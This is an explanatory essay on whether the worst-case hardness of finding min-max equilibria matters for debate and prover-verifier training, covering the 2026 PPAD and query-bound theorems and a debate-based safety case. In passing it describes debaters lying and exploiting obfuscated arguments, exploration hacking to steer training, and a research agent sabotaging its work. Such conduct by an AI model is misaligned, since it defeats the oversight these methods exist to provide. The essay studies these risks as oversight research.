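# Does the worst-case hardness of min-max optimization matter for debate and prover-verifier training?

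## The training games and the question of whether they can be solved

Debate and prover-verifier games are training methods for scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily check. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and training rewards each according to the judge's verdict. In a prover-verifier game, a prover tries to convince a verifier, usually a weaker system, which learns to accept only correct claims. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy in both games, so that systems that have each learned to play as well as possible will give correct answers.

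Even if every equilibrium of the game is honest, the hope depends on training reaching one. Complexity theorists have proved that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, no efficient algorithm finds even a weak, local kind of equilibrium in every game of this general type. It matters whether their theorems bear on real oversight training, because the main theoretical safety arguments for debate hold only at equilibrium. If training stops elsewhere, those arguments give no assurance that the debaters are honest.

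### A code review as a game

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. One model writes the change and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, claiming that a software library it calls does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A human judge now only has to look up a version number. The verdict supplies a reward for both models, even though the judge never reads the whole pull request.

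The same task could become a prover-verifier game in which the reviewer outputs a probability that the code is correct, and training scores that probability against a known answer, such as the result of hidden tests. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI in roughly this way on grade-school mathematics. Their prover switched between a "helpful" role, which earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which earned reward for convincing but incorrect ones.

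In mathematical form, let $q$ be a coding task drawn from a distribution $\mu$, let $x$ stand for the reviewer's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and let $y$ stand for the coder's. The judge awards the coder a payoff $V(q;x,y)$ between −1 and 1, and the reviewer receives the negative of it. Averaging over tasks gives one function of the two sets of weights, which the reviewer's training pushes down and the coder's pushes up:

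$$f(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[V(q;x,y)\big],\qquad \min_x\max_y f(x,y).$$

This form fits a debate between two separately trained networks, but it only partly fits prover-verifier games. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the original version, in which the verifier's loss is $-\log p$ for the correct answer and the prover's loss is $-\log p$ for the answer it defends, where $p$ is the probability the verifier assigns to that answer. The two losses are the same when the defended answer is correct, so the players cooperate in that case and conflict when the answer is wrong.

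### What would count as a solution

A toy game helps distinguish several relevant notions of equilibrium. A chaser picks a point $x$ between 0 and 1, and a runner picks a point $y$ in the same range. The chaser tries to minimize the payoff $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$, while the runner tries to maximize it.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone:

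$$f(x^*,y)\le f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x,y^*)\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

The toy game has no such pair, because the chaser always wants to step onto the runner and the runner always wants to be at the end farther from the chaser. The game has an equilibrium only if the players may randomise. The chaser then stands in the middle, the runner tosses a coin to choose between the two ends, and the expected payoff is 1/4. A setting of network weights is like a single position in the game, even if the network's outputs are random, so a min-max problem over weights may have no Nash equilibrium.

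A **Stackelberg equilibrium** is the best commitment for a player who moves first, given that the other responds as well as it can. Which player leads makes a difference:

$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\max_y f(x,y)\quad\text{or}\quad y^*\in\arg\max_y\min_x f(x,y).$$

If the chaser moves first, it picks the middle and the payoff is 1/4. If the runner moves first, the chaser catches it wherever it goes and the payoff is 0.

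The order of play also affects honesty. Anil and colleagues looked for protocols in which some prover can get every true claim accepted and no prover can get a false one accepted. They proved that when the verifier commits to its strategy before the problem is given, the Stackelberg equilibria are the protocols with this property. When the prover commits first, its best strategy is to give the verifier no useful information. When both move simultaneously, the Nash equilibria also include one in which the verifier ignores the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) likewise matches valid proof systems with approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the opposite order for prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks a claim into subclaims and the estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover leads because their proof builds the estimator's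 winning strategy from a prover strategy that is already fixed.

**Exploitability** measures the distance from a Nash equilibrium as the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

$$\mathcal{E}(x,y)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When both players are at 1/2, the chaser cannot gain by moving, but the runner could gain 1/4 by jumping to an end, so exploitability is 1/4.

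The weakest notion is the **first-order equilibrium**, the target of the main hardness theorems. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, define it by two conditions, which must hold for every permitted alternative $x'$ and $y'$:

$$-\nabla_x f(x,y)^{\top}(x'-x)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \nabla_y f(x,y)^{\top}(y'-y)\le\varepsilon.$$

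This means that neither player can noticeably improve its payoff, to first order, by moving in any direction. The condition holds when both players stand at 1/2, because the slope of $(x-y)^2$ is zero there, even though the runner would do better elsewhere. Every Nash equilibrium meets the first-order conditions, but some points that meet them are not Nash equilibria. A proof that first-order equilibria are hard to find is therefore a strong result, but reaching one gives little evidence about whether the debaters are honest.

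**Gradient descent-ascent** is the simplest training rule for such games. Each player takes a small step of size $\eta$ along its own gradient, and a projection $\Pi$ keeps it inside the permitted range:

$$x\leftarrow\Pi\big(x-\eta\nabla_x f(x,y)\big),\qquad y\leftarrow\Pi\big(y+\eta\nabla_y f(x,y)\big).$$

The first-order equilibria are the points where this rule leaves both players in place. Suppose the chaser starts at 0.2 and the runner at 0.5. Both move right at the same speed until the runner reaches the wall at 1 and the chaser catches up. Training has converged, but exploitability is 1, the worst possible value, because the runner could still jump to 0. In other games the rule never converges. For example, if $f(x,y)=xy$ and both players can move to either side of zero, each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium at the origin.

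Ordinary minimisation is easier. If the gradient of a function changes at a rate of at most one, a gradient step lowers the function by at least half the squared length of the gradient. While that length exceeds $\varepsilon$, each step lowers the function by at least $\varepsilon^2/2$, so a function with values between 0 and 1 allows at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ such steps. This argument needs a quantity that falls at every step. In general, a min-max game has no such quantity, because a step that helps one player hurts the other.

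### Worst-case hardness, reductions and PPAD

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of instances. For example, finding a first-order equilibrium is a problem, and each payoff function $f$ is an instance of it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, and P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve. A problem is worst-case hard if no efficient algorithm solves every instance, which is usually shown by assuming a standard conjecture. Most instances of a worst-case hard problem, or even all those that arise in practice, may still be easy.

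The usual tool for proving hardness is a reduction, an efficient translation from one problem into another. If every instance of problem A translates into an instance of problem B, and a solution to that instance translates back into a solution to the original, then B is at least as hard as A.

NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. The standard example is deciding whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one that works may require searching through exponentially many. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NP differs from P, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently. If so, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

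NP-hardness is a poor fit for equilibrium problems because a first-order equilibrium always exists and the only difficulty is finding it. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD for searches of this kind. It is the class of problems in which a path-following argument guarantees a solution. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) describe its model problem, End-of-the-Line, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. The problem uses a graph whose nodes are all strings of $N$ bits. One small program computes the successor of any given node, another computes its predecessor, and the all-zeros node has a successor but no predecessor. A path that starts there cannot go on forever, because the graph is finite, and it cannot loop back onto itself, because each node has at most one predecessor. The path must therefore end somewhere, and the task is to find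 an end other than the starting point. Following the path works, but it may mean visiting most of the $2^N$ nodes. With $N=100$, a machine that checked a billion nodes a second could need some 40 trillion years. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

Finding Nash equilibria in general games is the best-known PPAD-hard problem, but an efficient algorithm exists for two-player zero-sum games when a table of manageable size can list every strategy. A neural network's weights have too many possible settings to list this way. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that when payoffs can be arbitrary smooth functions of the weights, finding even a first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

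### Where the safety arguments need an equilibrium

The original debate proposal already depended on whether the training game could be solved. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started from the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that held, they hoped that both agents would tell the truth in all Nash equilibria, that some version of gradient descent could find approximate Nash equilibria, and that training would be stable around them. But they knew of no theory that explains why self-play (training a system against copies of itself) should converge stably to optimal play, and they described how it could fail. Both agents could learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer met any, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

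In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, turned the proposal into a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an "approximate global equilibrium" of the debate game.
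2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set bound.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The equilibrium in the first claim is over weights or policies, so it requires that neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to different ones. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts. First, an efficient pair of models at equilibrium must exist, which a proof could establish. Second, training must settle at a local equilibrium, and they would accept diminishing returns and roughly reasonable outputs as evidence that it has. Third, the local equilibrium must be approximately global. For this they cite the efficient algorithms for tabular games, but they call the evidence weak and note that debate is not such a game.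 Gradient descent might stop at a local minimum, and they have no good evidence that it won't. They guess that the main danger is instead exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

UK AISI's alignment team admits the same thing in general terms in its research agenda. The agenda's guarantees are about the equilibria of games, so the team needs some reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it converges. Learning theory gives such a reason only for convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones in which every local optimum is global). In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the agenda, Pfau proposes combining a theorem about equilibria with empirical evidence that training has reached one.

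How close training must come to an exact equilibrium depends on the protocol. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every $\alpha$-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly, provided that its arguments meet certain conditions and $\alpha<\epsilon/\rho^{k+1}$. Here $k$ is the number of levels of subclaims and $\rho$ measures how strongly small errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. With $\rho=4$, five levels and a target of 95 per cent, the guarantee requires each player to be within about 2.4 millionths of its best achievable payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training by standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. Kirchner and colleagues, who trained language models, write that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an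 equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and aim for an approximate local one.

### Two readings of the hardness theorems

On one view, the theorems have little bearing on trained networks. A worst-case proof needs only one family of bad instances, and the PPAD-hardness proofs construct theirs by encoding logic circuits in the payoff function, which is not how a code-review game would arise. Training an ordinary neural network to its optimum is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet engineers train networks every day. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by the success of self-play in Go and chess. Theorists have also found classes of games that simple methods can handle. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how to reach a first-order equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to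 $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as in plain minimisation, when the payoffs satisfy a local regularity condition and a compactness condition. Someone who holds this view would ask which such conditions real oversight games satisfy, and would expect them to satisfy enough for simple methods to work.

The opposing view is that the hardness theorems do apply to oversight games. Bernasconi and Castiglioni present computational hardness as the underlying reason that adversarial training has long been frustrating, particularly for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They count alignment among the applications of min-max optimisation. On this view, the everyday success of neural network training is a doubtful precedent, because local solutions are tractable in minimisation but become hard once there is an opponent.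 Hard instances don't require exotic payoffs either. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) obtain PPAD-hardness with quadratic payoffs in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. A safety case also requires more than a system that performs well, since its first claim is about a global equilibrium, and nobody has shown that debate between neural networks has the structure that the positive theorems require. Debaters may even have a reason to seek out hard instances, because a dishonest debater can benefit from an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

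## What the worst-case hardness theorems prove

The hardness theorems all concern one search problem. An instance consists of a circuit that computes a payoff $f(x,y)$, another that computes its gradient, an accuracy $\varepsilon$, and bounds on the size of $f$ and on how fast $f$ and its gradient can change. One player controls $x$ and the other controls $y$, each a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The task is to output a pair $(x,y)$ that meets the first-order conditions to within $\varepsilon$. In an oversight game, $x$ and $y$ would be the weights of two networks, rescaled to fit the range, and $d$ could be in the billions. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the instance, so it may, for example, take a hundred times as long to be ten times as accurate.

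Every instance has a solution because one step of gradient descent-ascent is a continuous map from the players' range to itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any such map leaves at least one point in place. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding such a point is in PPAD, so it is no harder than End-of-the-Line. Theorists did not prove until 2026 that it is also no easier when each player can move freely.

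### Coupled and separate constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness in 2020, but only for games in which one player's position restricts the other's. Their construction requires $x$ and $y$ to stay very close together, and the proof relies mainly on this coupling.

To see how, let $F$ be a rule that attaches an arrow to every point of the box. A particle that drifts along the arrows comes to rest where the arrow vanishes or pushes straight into a wall. For some rules $F$, finding such a resting point is PPAD-hard. Now take the payoff $f(x,y)=(y-x)^{\top}F(x)$. The minimising player moves along $-\nabla_x f$ and the maximising player along $\nabla_y f$:

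$$-\nabla_x f=F(x)-J_F(x)^{\top}(y-x),\qquad \nabla_y f=F(x),$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. As long as the constraint keeps $y-x$ tiny, the extra term hardly matters. Both players then drift along the same arrows, and an equilibrium of the game gives a resting point of $F$. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, made this embedding explicit. It gave them a much shorter proof, with a payoff that is quadratic in $x$ and only linear in $y$.

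The hardness in their games came from the coupling between the players' constraints. When the constraints are separate, payoffs that are linear in $y$ are tractable, and known methods need a number of gradient queries polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. In the code-review game, the reviewer's permitted weights do not depend on the coder's, so there was good reason to think the theorem had no bearing on oversight training. That changed in February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness for games in which each player has its own box.

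### How the February 2026 reduction works

The reduction translates End-of-the-Line into two other PPAD-hard problems and combines them into a single payoff. Any first-order equilibrium of the resulting game yields a solution to at least one of the two problems.

The first problem, PureCircuit, is a puzzle about logic gates wired in loops. Each node of the circuit must receive the value 0, 1 or "undefined". A NOR gate must output 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A Purify gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must repeat it, and if the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Suppose a Purify gate takes node $u$ as input and outputs to nodes $v$ and $w$, and a NOR gate takes $v$ and $w$ as inputs and outputs to $u$. If $u$ is 0 or 1, then $v$ and $w$ both repeat it, and the NOR gate requires $u$ to have the opposite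 value. So $u$ must be undefined, which works if, for example, $v$ is 0 and $w$ is undefined. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a consistent assignment for a large circuit.

The second problem, LinVI, asks for a resting point of a linear rule $F(z)=Az+b$ in a box with $m$ dimensions.

Earlier proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to find relied on imitation, in which one player earns its payoff by copying the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because a payoff that rewards $x$ for approaching $y$ also rewards $y$ for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode the circuit's values in the distance between the players. Each node $q$ has its own variables $x^q$ and $y^q$. The node counts as 0 if the squared distance between them is at most $3m$, as 1 if it is at least $3m+1$, and as undefined in between. A smooth function $s_q$ takes the distances at the nodes that feed into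 $q$ and computes the value that $q$ should have. The payoff contains the product $s_qH_q$, where the linking term $H_q$ depends only on $q$'s own variables. This product should drive $x^q$ and $y^q$ apart when $s_q=1$, and nothing should drive them apart when $s_q=0$.

The trouble is that $q$ also feeds other gates. A player can profit from moving $x^q$ because of what the move does further along the circuit, and this adds an unwanted term $2(x^q-y^q)\Delta_q$ to the gradient, where the size of $\Delta_q$ is not known in advance. To cancel it, the reduction gives each node $n$ copies of its variables and adds a squared distance to each copy, with evenly spaced weights $M_1,\dots,M_n$ that run from negative to positive:

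$$f(x,y)=\sum_q s_q(x,y)\,H_q(x,y)+\sum_q\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i\,\|x_i^q-y_i^q\|^2.$$

The noise then enters the gradient of copy $i$ only through the sum $M_i+\Delta_q$. If this sum is far from zero, the copy behaves like the chaser and runner game of the previous section, whose payoff was also a squared distance. In that game, the two players stand on the same spot at every first-order equilibrium, but here the linking term can hold them apart by an amount of order $1/|M_i+\Delta_q|$. Because the weights are evenly spaced, these gaps add up across the copies like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, which grows only as fast as $\log n$. The noise depends on the size of these gaps, so it also grows like $\log n$, while the range of the weights grows in proportion to $n$. With enough copies, some of the weights must nearly cancel the noise, and in those copies only the linking term matters.

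A linking term that always drove the players apart would finish the proof, but no such term exists. The bound on the noise requires $H_q$ to vanish whenever $x^q=y^q$, and Brouwer's theorem then implies that $H_q$ has an equilibrium with $x^q=y^q$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni cannot remove these unwanted solutions, so they make them hard to find. They set

$$H_q(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i^q-x_i^q)^{\top}F(x_i^q),$$

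which is the payoff from the coupled games, with the LinVI rule as $F$. Suppose that $s_q=1$ and that the players still stand almost together in a copy where the noise has cancelled. Both of them are then at rest under the arrows of $F$, so their position solves LinVI.

The thresholds $3m$ and $3m+1$ come from counting copies. If $s_q=0$, at most two copies can have more than a negligible gap. Each of these adds at most $m$ to the squared distance and the rest add at most $m$ in total, so the sum is at most $3m$ and the node correctly counts as 0. If $s_q=1$ and no copy solves LinVI, many copies have a noticeable gap, so the sum exceeds $3m+1$ and the node correctly counts as 1. Therefore, at any first-order equilibrium, either some copy solves LinVI or the gaps encode a solution to PureCircuit, and either solution yields a solution to the end-of-the-line problem.

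### Query bounds and simpler payoffs

One could doubt that this result applies to training, because its proof relies on the conjecture that PPAD differs from P and uses payoffs that contain whole circuits of threshold functions. Papers published in May and June 2026 addressed both issues.

In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on a conjecture. It applies to algorithms that learn about the game only by querying the value and gradient of $f$ at points they choose. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $d$, even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially with $d$ and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. The bound still holds if the algorithm can also query second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed order. It therefore covers gradient descent-ascent and its variants with momentum or curvature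 information, and no update rule of this type can be efficient in every game. The proof keeps the structure of the February reduction but changes both ingredients. It adds a gate to the circuit that evaluates a hidden function, and it replaces LinVI, which an algorithm can solve with few queries, with the general problem of finding a Brouwer fixed point.

In June, two groups independently proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when $f$ is a quadratic polynomial. Bernasconi and colleagues replaced the threshold functions with extra variables that the minimising player controls. Terms with very different weights force these variables to take their values in the right order, so that a gate's inputs are read before its output is computed. The resulting polynomial had degree three, and adding more variables reduced the degree to two. The problem remains hard even if no variable is squared and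 each variable appears in at most three terms. Two is the lowest degree at which the problem could be hard, because it is easy when $f$ is linear.

The other group, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, reached the same conclusion through games between teams in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026). If no variable in the payoff is squared, each variable can stand for a separate player who picks one of two actions with a certain probability, and all the variables on one side form a team. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even in two-against-two games, although linear programming solves one-against-one games quickly. Team games are harder because teammates cannot coordinate a joint change of strategy. The group thinks this explains an earlier finding that some natural learning rules fail to converge in two-against-two games.

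This result helps explain why easy algorithms for tabular games do not carry over to neural networks. A player with a table can shift probability directly from one complete strategy to another, but a network can change its strategy only by changing many individual weights. The effect of each weight depends on the others, much as the success of one teammate's action depends on what the other teammates do.

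### Why minimisation is easier

As the previous section showed, minimisation takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient steps, even with a box constraint, because the function's value falls at every step. A quantity that falls at every step is called a potential function. An algorithm that follows the path in an End-of-the-Line instance has no such quantity to track. At each node it can find the next one, but it cannot tell how much of the path remains.

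Complexity theorists have separate classes for these two guarantees. PLS contains the search problems that must have a solution because each improving step lowers a potential function. CLS contains continuous problems that have a potential function and a continuous rule for improving it. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. They also showed that finding a stationary point of a smooth function of only two variables is as hard as any problem in CLS.

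So minimisation is not easy at every accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-100}$, gradient descent's $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps are far too many, and no known method is always efficient at such accuracies. Minimisation and min-max problems differ at moderate accuracies, where $1/\varepsilon$ is polynomial in $d$. Gradient descent is efficient for minimisation at these accuracies, but finding a first-order min-max equilibrium is still PPAD-hard.

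A short calculation shows why a game usually has no potential of the simplest kind. Suppose each player controls one number, and gradient descent-ascent amounted to plain gradient descent on some function $p(x,y)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial y}=-\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

Differentiating the first equation with respect to $y$ and the second with respect to $x$ gives two expressions for the same mixed derivative of $p$, one equal to $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$ and the other to its negative. Both must therefore be zero, so $f$ has the form $g(x)+h(y)$ and neither player's choice affects the other's incentives. Any interaction between the players adds some rotation to their movement, as in the game $f(x,y)=xy$, where they spiral.

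Other potentials may still exist. When $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, for example, suitable methods bring the players steadily closer to an equilibrium, so their distance from it is a potential. But the PPAD-hardness theorem makes it unlikely that every min-max game has an easily computed potential and a rule that always lowers it, because the problem would then belong to CLS, which complexity theorists believe is strictly smaller than PPAD.

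The most recent result, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026), covers games in which each player controls a single number. The proof encodes paths in a square grid so that gradient descent-ascent can come to rest only where a path begins or ends. Finding a resting point to accuracy $\varepsilon$ is CLS-hard, and a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries. At an accuracy of one in a million, that is only about a thousand queries, up to a constant factor. These small games are therefore hard only when the answer must be accurate to a great many digits, which training does not need. The PPAD-hard games are hard even at moderate accuracy, but they need many variables.

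### What the theorems leave open

Each theorem shows that some payoffs are hard, but none shows that a judge's verdicts produce such a payoff. If the judge could be any function, debate would be just as hard, because each debater could output its own list of weights and the judge could award the payoff $f$ from the reduction. Any claim that debate training is tractable must therefore rely on some property of real judges, tasks or networks. But a real judge reads arguments about code, so showing that debate training is intractable would require building a hard payoff from a judge that a developer might plausibly use. The quadratic results make such a construction seem less far-fetched, but they still let the theorist choose every coefficient.

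The theorems also describe how the required work grows with the size of the game, and they imply very little about games of any particular size. In the February reduction, each node has more than $2^{64}$ copies of its variables, about 18 billion billion, so the constructed games are far larger than any existing network. Bernasconi and colleagues prove an exponential query bound, but they use "exponential" to mean $2^{d^c}$ for some positive constant $c$, and the exponents in their proof combine to give $c=1/36$. For a game with a trillion variables per player, $d^{1/36}$ is about 2, so unless the hidden constants are very large, the bound rules out nothing at the scale of current training. Sharper proofs might give much stronger results at practical sizes, since any polynomial size was enough for both papers' results.

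The theorems also leave a gap on accuracy, because the PPAD and query bounds apply only when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of variables grows. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an algorithm that uses about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ queries might exist, and Bernasconi and colleagues list this as an open problem. The gap is relevant to prover-estimator debate because the accuracy required there does not depend directly on the number of weights. The 2.4 millionths in the previous section's example is a fixed number, so the hardness theorems do not formally cover it. But at that accuracy, $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ queries would be far too many for such an algorithm to help anyone train debaters.

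The gap also exists only for first-order equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has even an approximate global min-max solution, at a fixed error. The first claim in UK AISI's safety case requires an approximate global equilibrium, which for general payoffs is a harder problem than the one in the 2026 theorems.

### Whether hard instances are isolated

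Worst-case hardness would matter less if a little noise made hard games easy. Noise has this effect on linear programs that are hard for the simplex method, which takes exponential time on carefully built examples but runs fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the worst instance it can, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the analyst works out the algorithm's average running time. For a version of the simplex method, that average is polynomial, so its bad instances are isolated.

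*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009), by Chen, Deng and Teng, studies two-player games whose payoffs need not sum to zero. It shows that adding small random noise to the payoffs does not make Nash equilibria easy to find, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. This is because an accurate equilibrium of the slightly changed game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original, and approximate equilibria are already hard to find.

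The same argument works for min-max games. If noise changes each first-order gain by at most $\varepsilon/2$, any $\varepsilon/2$-approximate equilibrium of the noisy game is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original. An algorithm that solved typical noisy versions of every game would therefore solve the original games. But the argument covers only noise smaller than $\varepsilon$, and in the games of the February reduction $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-42}$. Ordinary training adds far more noise because each step uses a random sample of tasks.

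Larger noise needs a different proof, which *Smoothed Complexity of 2-Player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein, 2020) provides. It shows that two-player games stay PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even when the noise is a constant fraction of the payoffs, so hard games of this type are clearly not isolated. However, the theorem concerns games that are not zero-sum. Linear programming solves zero-sum payoff tables with or without noise, so the result has no direct bearing on debate payoffs. It does weaken the general hope that PPAD-hard problems become easy outside a few contrived examples.

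Cryptographers need problems that are hard on almost every randomly chosen instance, so their work offers another kind of evidence. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015), Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen described how to generate random End-of-the-Line instances that no efficient algorithm can solve, except with negligible probability. Each step along the path in such an instance needs a kind of signature that only a scrambled program can produce, so nobody can jump ahead to the end. Their result assumes that certain functions are very hard to invert and that programs can be scrambled securely, using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique is unrelated to the obfuscated arguments of debate.

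The February reduction turns each of these instances into a min-max game, so under the same assumptions a computer can randomly generate zero-sum games whose first-order equilibria are almost always infeasible to find. Typical instances of a natural-looking distribution can therefore be hard, even though PPAD-hardness is a worst-case notion. The result doesn't show how often such games come up in training, because each one has a cryptographic puzzle built into its payoff, and there is no known reason why the verdicts of a judge who reads code reviews would contain one.

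## The comparison with NP-hard neural network training

Training a single neural network is also hard in the worst case. Theorists proved the first such results in the 1980s, yet engineers have since successfully trained networks with hundreds of billions of weights. This precedent is a good reason not to predict failure from a hardness theorem. It applies well to training one debater against a fixed opponent, but less well to training two debaters together, because much of what makes ordinary training reliable depends on there being only one learner.

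### Hardness results for a single network

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node gives one of two outputs, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds fits a given set of examples.

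Their proof is a reduction from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of dividing items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are $s_1,s_2,s_3$ and the listed subsets are $\{s_1,s_2\}$ and $\{s_2,s_3\}$. Each input bit stands for an item. The examples for the empty set (000) and the two listed subsets (110 and 011) have positive labels, and those for the single items (100, 010 and 001) have negative labels.

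Each hidden node corresponds to a plane that divides the input space in two. In the main case of the proof, the network accepts only points on the origin's side of both planes. Each single item must therefore lie on the far side of at least one plane, which sorts the items into two groups. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ were both on the far side of the same plane, their sum, 110, would be too, but it has a positive label. So weights that fit every example also solve the puzzle, in this case by separating $s_2$ from the other two items. Six more examples rule out other uses of the output node.

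Later theorems are stronger. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that the problem can be hard even when each example consists of only two numbers. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training to an exact optimum is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is probably harder than any in NP. But they did not know whether getting within a small error of the optimum is also hard, and they described their theorem as only an indication of practical difficulty.

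The comparison with debate is most persuasive as history. Blum and Rivest noted that back-propagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, ran very slowly, and they offered their theorem as support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult. By 2014, when Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir published *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, engineers were training networks successfully on many tasks. Livni and colleagues credited smoother activation functions, penalties on large weights and networks bigger than the task required. The theorem was still true, but it had proved a poor guide to what engineers could do. Bernasconi and Castiglioni now link PPAD-hardness to the difficulties of adversarial training, and an optimist would expect PPAD-hardness to be a similarly poor guide to practice.

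One important difference is that the NP-hardness results are about finding the best possible fit, while the min-max results apply even when the goal is only a local solution.

### Why training works anyway

Blum and Rivest's theorem is about finding the best weights for a fixed network, but as they noted, an engineer can choose a different network. In one variant of their problem, the output node computes "exactly one of the two", and training is still NP-complete. Yet a single node can fit any examples that this network can fit if its inputs also include the products of all pairs of the original inputs, and linear programming can find its weights efficiently.

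Extra width has a similar effect. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Livni and colleagues point out that if the earlier weights are random, this layer will usually represent the examples by linearly independent vectors. The output weights alone can then fit any labels, and finding them is a convex problem. They also generated data from a random network with 60 hidden neurons and trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on it. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of examples, converged much faster on the larger networks. These results don't conflict with the hardness proofs, which concern networks with far fewer units than examples, as *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) explains for its own results.

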